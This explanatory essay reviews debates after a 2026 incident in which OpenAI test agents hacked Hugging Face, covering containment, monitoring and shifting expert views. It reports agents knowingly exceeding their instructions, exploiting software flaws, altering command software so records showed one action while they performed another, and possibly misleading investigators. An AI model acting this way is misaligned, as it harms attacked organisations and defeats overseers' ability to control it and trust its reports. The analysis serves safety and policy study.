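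The strongest reply is that people could still intervene. Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the attack an early example of AI that has "gone rogue" but points out that the agents never copied themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. The company could therefore have stopped them by switching off its own machines. According to The Indian Express, Kapoor and Narayanan also stress that humans could step in. But OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the intrusion until a week after Hugging Face had shut them out, so until then its ability to switch off the machines was of limited use.

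Cotra thinks waiting for more cases is dangerous. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, she describes the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last one. According to Globaia's summary, she reasons that these agents weren't trying hard to be sneaky, whereas a later group might cover its tracks. The investigation gives this some support. Platformer quotes the investigators as saying they can't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol, which they used to analyse the transcripts, lied to or deliberately misled them. They noticed no specific case of this but weren't confident they would have detected one.

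However, a visible warning can prompt the response that prevents the next disaster. The forum post *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes its writer's continuing expectation that politicians and the public will crack down on AI companies once the danger becomes real. Some governments have reacted. In September, the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them, according to Hindustan Times.

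However, the reaction came only after an attack on another company. OpenAI had continued its tests despite the warning signs in May and June. A policy of waiting for evidence has to specify what evidence will be enough, or each small incident will look like a reason to wait for a larger one.

### Facts, forecasts and values

The disagreement is partly about what happened. In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Foreign Policy, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier compares the agents to a genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher didn't want. He writes that the model "didn't understand the difference" between solving the test and stealing the answers. Kanneganti likewise expects an agent to follow directions faithfully. Later evidence counts against both descriptions in this case, because the instructions set clear limits and the agents recognised that the attack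 went beyond them.

Schneier wrote before the investigators published their findings. In *AIs as Modern Genies*, Raghavan and Schneier (2026) develop the idea further and propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an agent's actions differ from what a person meant. The measure is useful for accidents caused by vague requests. It would also register the Hugging Face attack, but it wouldn't show whether an agent had misunderstood a limit or had understood and ignored it, and those faults need different fixes.

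It is harder to establish from the agents' written reasoning what they were trying to achieve. Kapoor and Narayanan, as summarised in The Indian Express, think the agents were still trying to complete their assigned tasks, and see little evidence that they had persistent goals of their own. Cotra reports that agents often aimed to help their peers or improve the group's capabilities even when this did not particularly benefit their task. According to Globaia, many agents volunteered for experiments that would ruin their own chance of passing.

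Such sacrifices are hard to explain if each agent acted only to pass its own test, but they don't establish a lasting goal. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents, so the agents may have carried a habit of cooperation too far. Further tests could show whether they still assist one another when every task is solvable, and whether a model trained without rewards for cooperation behaves the same way.

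The main disagreement over forecasts is whether containment can keep up with better models. The Indian Express says that the case for slowing development becomes much stronger if capable systems begin to defeat serious attempts to control them. Both sides can find support in the Hugging Face incident. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, which suggests that they defeated serious containment. But OpenAI had also let them share a server and carried on despite warning signs, which suggests that the containment wasn't serious enough. Repeated tests against containment that independent specialists have judged strong would be much better evidence.

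Some of the disagreement would remain even if everyone accepted the same forecast. Suppose, with invented figures, that accidents with agents cost companies $50 million a year and that a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. Ranked by expected loss, the catastrophe comes first once its yearly chance exceeds

$50 million / $1 trillion = 1 in 20,000

Hubinger's estimate, spread evenly over the decade, is about 1 in 100 a year, or 200 times that threshold. Three years without a catastrophe hardly help to test it, because they would be 97 per cent likely if the estimate were right and almost certain if the yearly chance were 1 in 20,000.

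Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk are too unreliable to inform policy. This is a strong objection to putting Hubinger's number into a formula, but it doesn't justify leaving catastrophes out of a ranking. Anyone who ranks risks by expected loss and omits catastrophes has in effect assumed that their probability is below the threshold.

A company may reasonably rank accidents first, since it answers to its own customers and couldn't prevent a global disaster alone. A government has to consider losses to everyone, so it could choose different priorities even if it agreed with the company on every probability.

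### Where the same safeguards help, and where they don't

People who fear loss of control often ask for ordinary security measures. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Hinton, signed an open letter asking organisations that develop, test or use AI systems capable of cyberattacks to "immediately adopt high-assurance containment systems". Observer's *Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton Call for A.I. Safeguards* (2026) reports that they also want an international body to set containment standards and track failures. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends managing the risk through where an agent is deployed, what opportunities it has to affect the world and what permissions it holds. Security specialists would call much of this least privilege.

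Bouke separates what an agent attempts from what its environment allows. This helps explain the agreement, because halving either factor halves the risk. A company that doesn't know whether its agent is misaligned can still narrow the agent's permissions. Developers control most of the training, while the organisations that run agents control most of the permissions, so a bank that puts permissions first and a laboratory that puts alignment first may both be right.

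An Observer columnist who advises companies recommends that no agent control the only authoritative record of what it did. The columnist illustrates this with the British bank Barings, which collapsed in 1995 after the trader Nick Leeson, who controlled the office that recorded his own trades, hid losses of about £827 million. The safeguard serves both concerns, because an independent log helps after an attack or an accident and also protects against an agent that falsifies its reports. Globaia describes a real case in which OpenAI's agents replaced part of the software that ran their commands so that the record could show one action while they performed another.

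Other safeguards overlap less.

| Safeguard | Attackers and accidents | Agents that overstep | Main cost or conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage, unless the agent finds a way around them | The agent can do less work |
| Human confirmation | Stops many harmful steps | Depends on an accurate account of the step | Users tire of it |
| Meta's "two of three" rule | Blocks a common route for data theft | Leaves a gap | Approval is needed only when all three risks are present |
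| Monitoring of written reasoning | Can reveal planted instructions | Offers evidence about why the agent acted | Training can make the reasoning less informative |
| Limits on who may use hacking skills | Hinder some criminals, but also defenders | Don't contain a developer's own test agents | Defenders may turn to other models |

A good defence against attackers can miss misaligned behaviour, and Meta's rule is an example. It lets an agent that never reads strangers' text hold private data and send messages externally without human approval. Such an agent is fairly safe from prompt injection, but if it oversteps, it has everything it needs to leak the data.

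Training can set the two aims against each other. A developer might penalise a model for writing about forbidden actions to make it more secure, but Lemieux and Abouzeid cite experiments in which penalising visible reasoning made that reasoning harder to monitor. The model may then look safer while investigators lose their best evidence of why it acts as it does. OpenAI suspects that training against prompt injection led to one agent's email-copying scripts, which is unconfirmed but suggests a similar conflict.

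Both sides can support better sandboxes, but their priorities conflict most directly over access to capable models. Schneier writes in Foreign Policy that when Hugging Face was under attack, it couldn't use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to analyse the intrusion because both companies had restricted the models' cybersecurity capabilities. It used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, instead. Schneier concludes that defenders need the best AI available, whereas someone mainly worried about agents that escape control would rather slow the spread of those same capabilities.

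### Who changed position after July 2026

In late July, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the Hugging Face attack implied. By mid-September several had, and the clearest change was in the views of Kapoor and Narayanan. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, described AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. According to The Indian Express, they now accept that companies have applied basic controls less well than the two had expected and that agents have become better at exploiting weak environments. They want better alignment as well as stronger external safeguards, but they don't conclude that humans are losing control of AI.

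Others who were already worried became more worried. Cotra revised her view of how severe an incident could be at this stage, and the forum writer grew more confident in earlier doubts about AI companies' safety culture. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI also all called for slower development. The Indian Express notes that their unusual agreement has drawn scepticism. That scepticism is fair because any rules on the pace of development would affect their businesses.

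Security specialists also disagreed about what the attack showed. The newsletter Contraptions describes sceptics who saw an ordinary case of failed sandboxing, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. In *When the attacker is an AI agent*, published by the security company Sophos, McKerchar writes that the attack "closes one debate" because it shows that AI can hack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) treats it as a warning to the people who defend hospitals, banks and public utilities. For them, the lesson would be much the same if a criminal had directed the agents.

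Think tanks were divided too, in one case within the same organisation. Two weeks before *On the Loose*, the Foundation for American Innovation had published *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026). "Normal accident" is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for a failure that is hard to avoid in a complex, tightly connected system. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, by the intern Carter Musheno, argues that policymakers pay too little attention to misalignment. But it also says that studies haven't demonstrated persistent malign goals in deployed models, and it recommends limited permissions, human approval and audit logs.

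Alignment researchers differ mainly over how close the danger is. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models was low as of 15 July. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, thought the attack on Hugging Face was more than halfway to a takeover. These judgements concern different companies and partly different questions, so both can be right.

Alignment researchers sometimes favour controls on AI more than security specialists do, which reverses the usual roles. Bengio and Hinton, who warned in 2024 that humanity could irreversibly lose control of AI, now ask for stronger containment. Schneier, who has spent his career in security, regards kill switches, export controls and pauses in research as futile, because capable models are spreading around the world and anyone can run the open ones.
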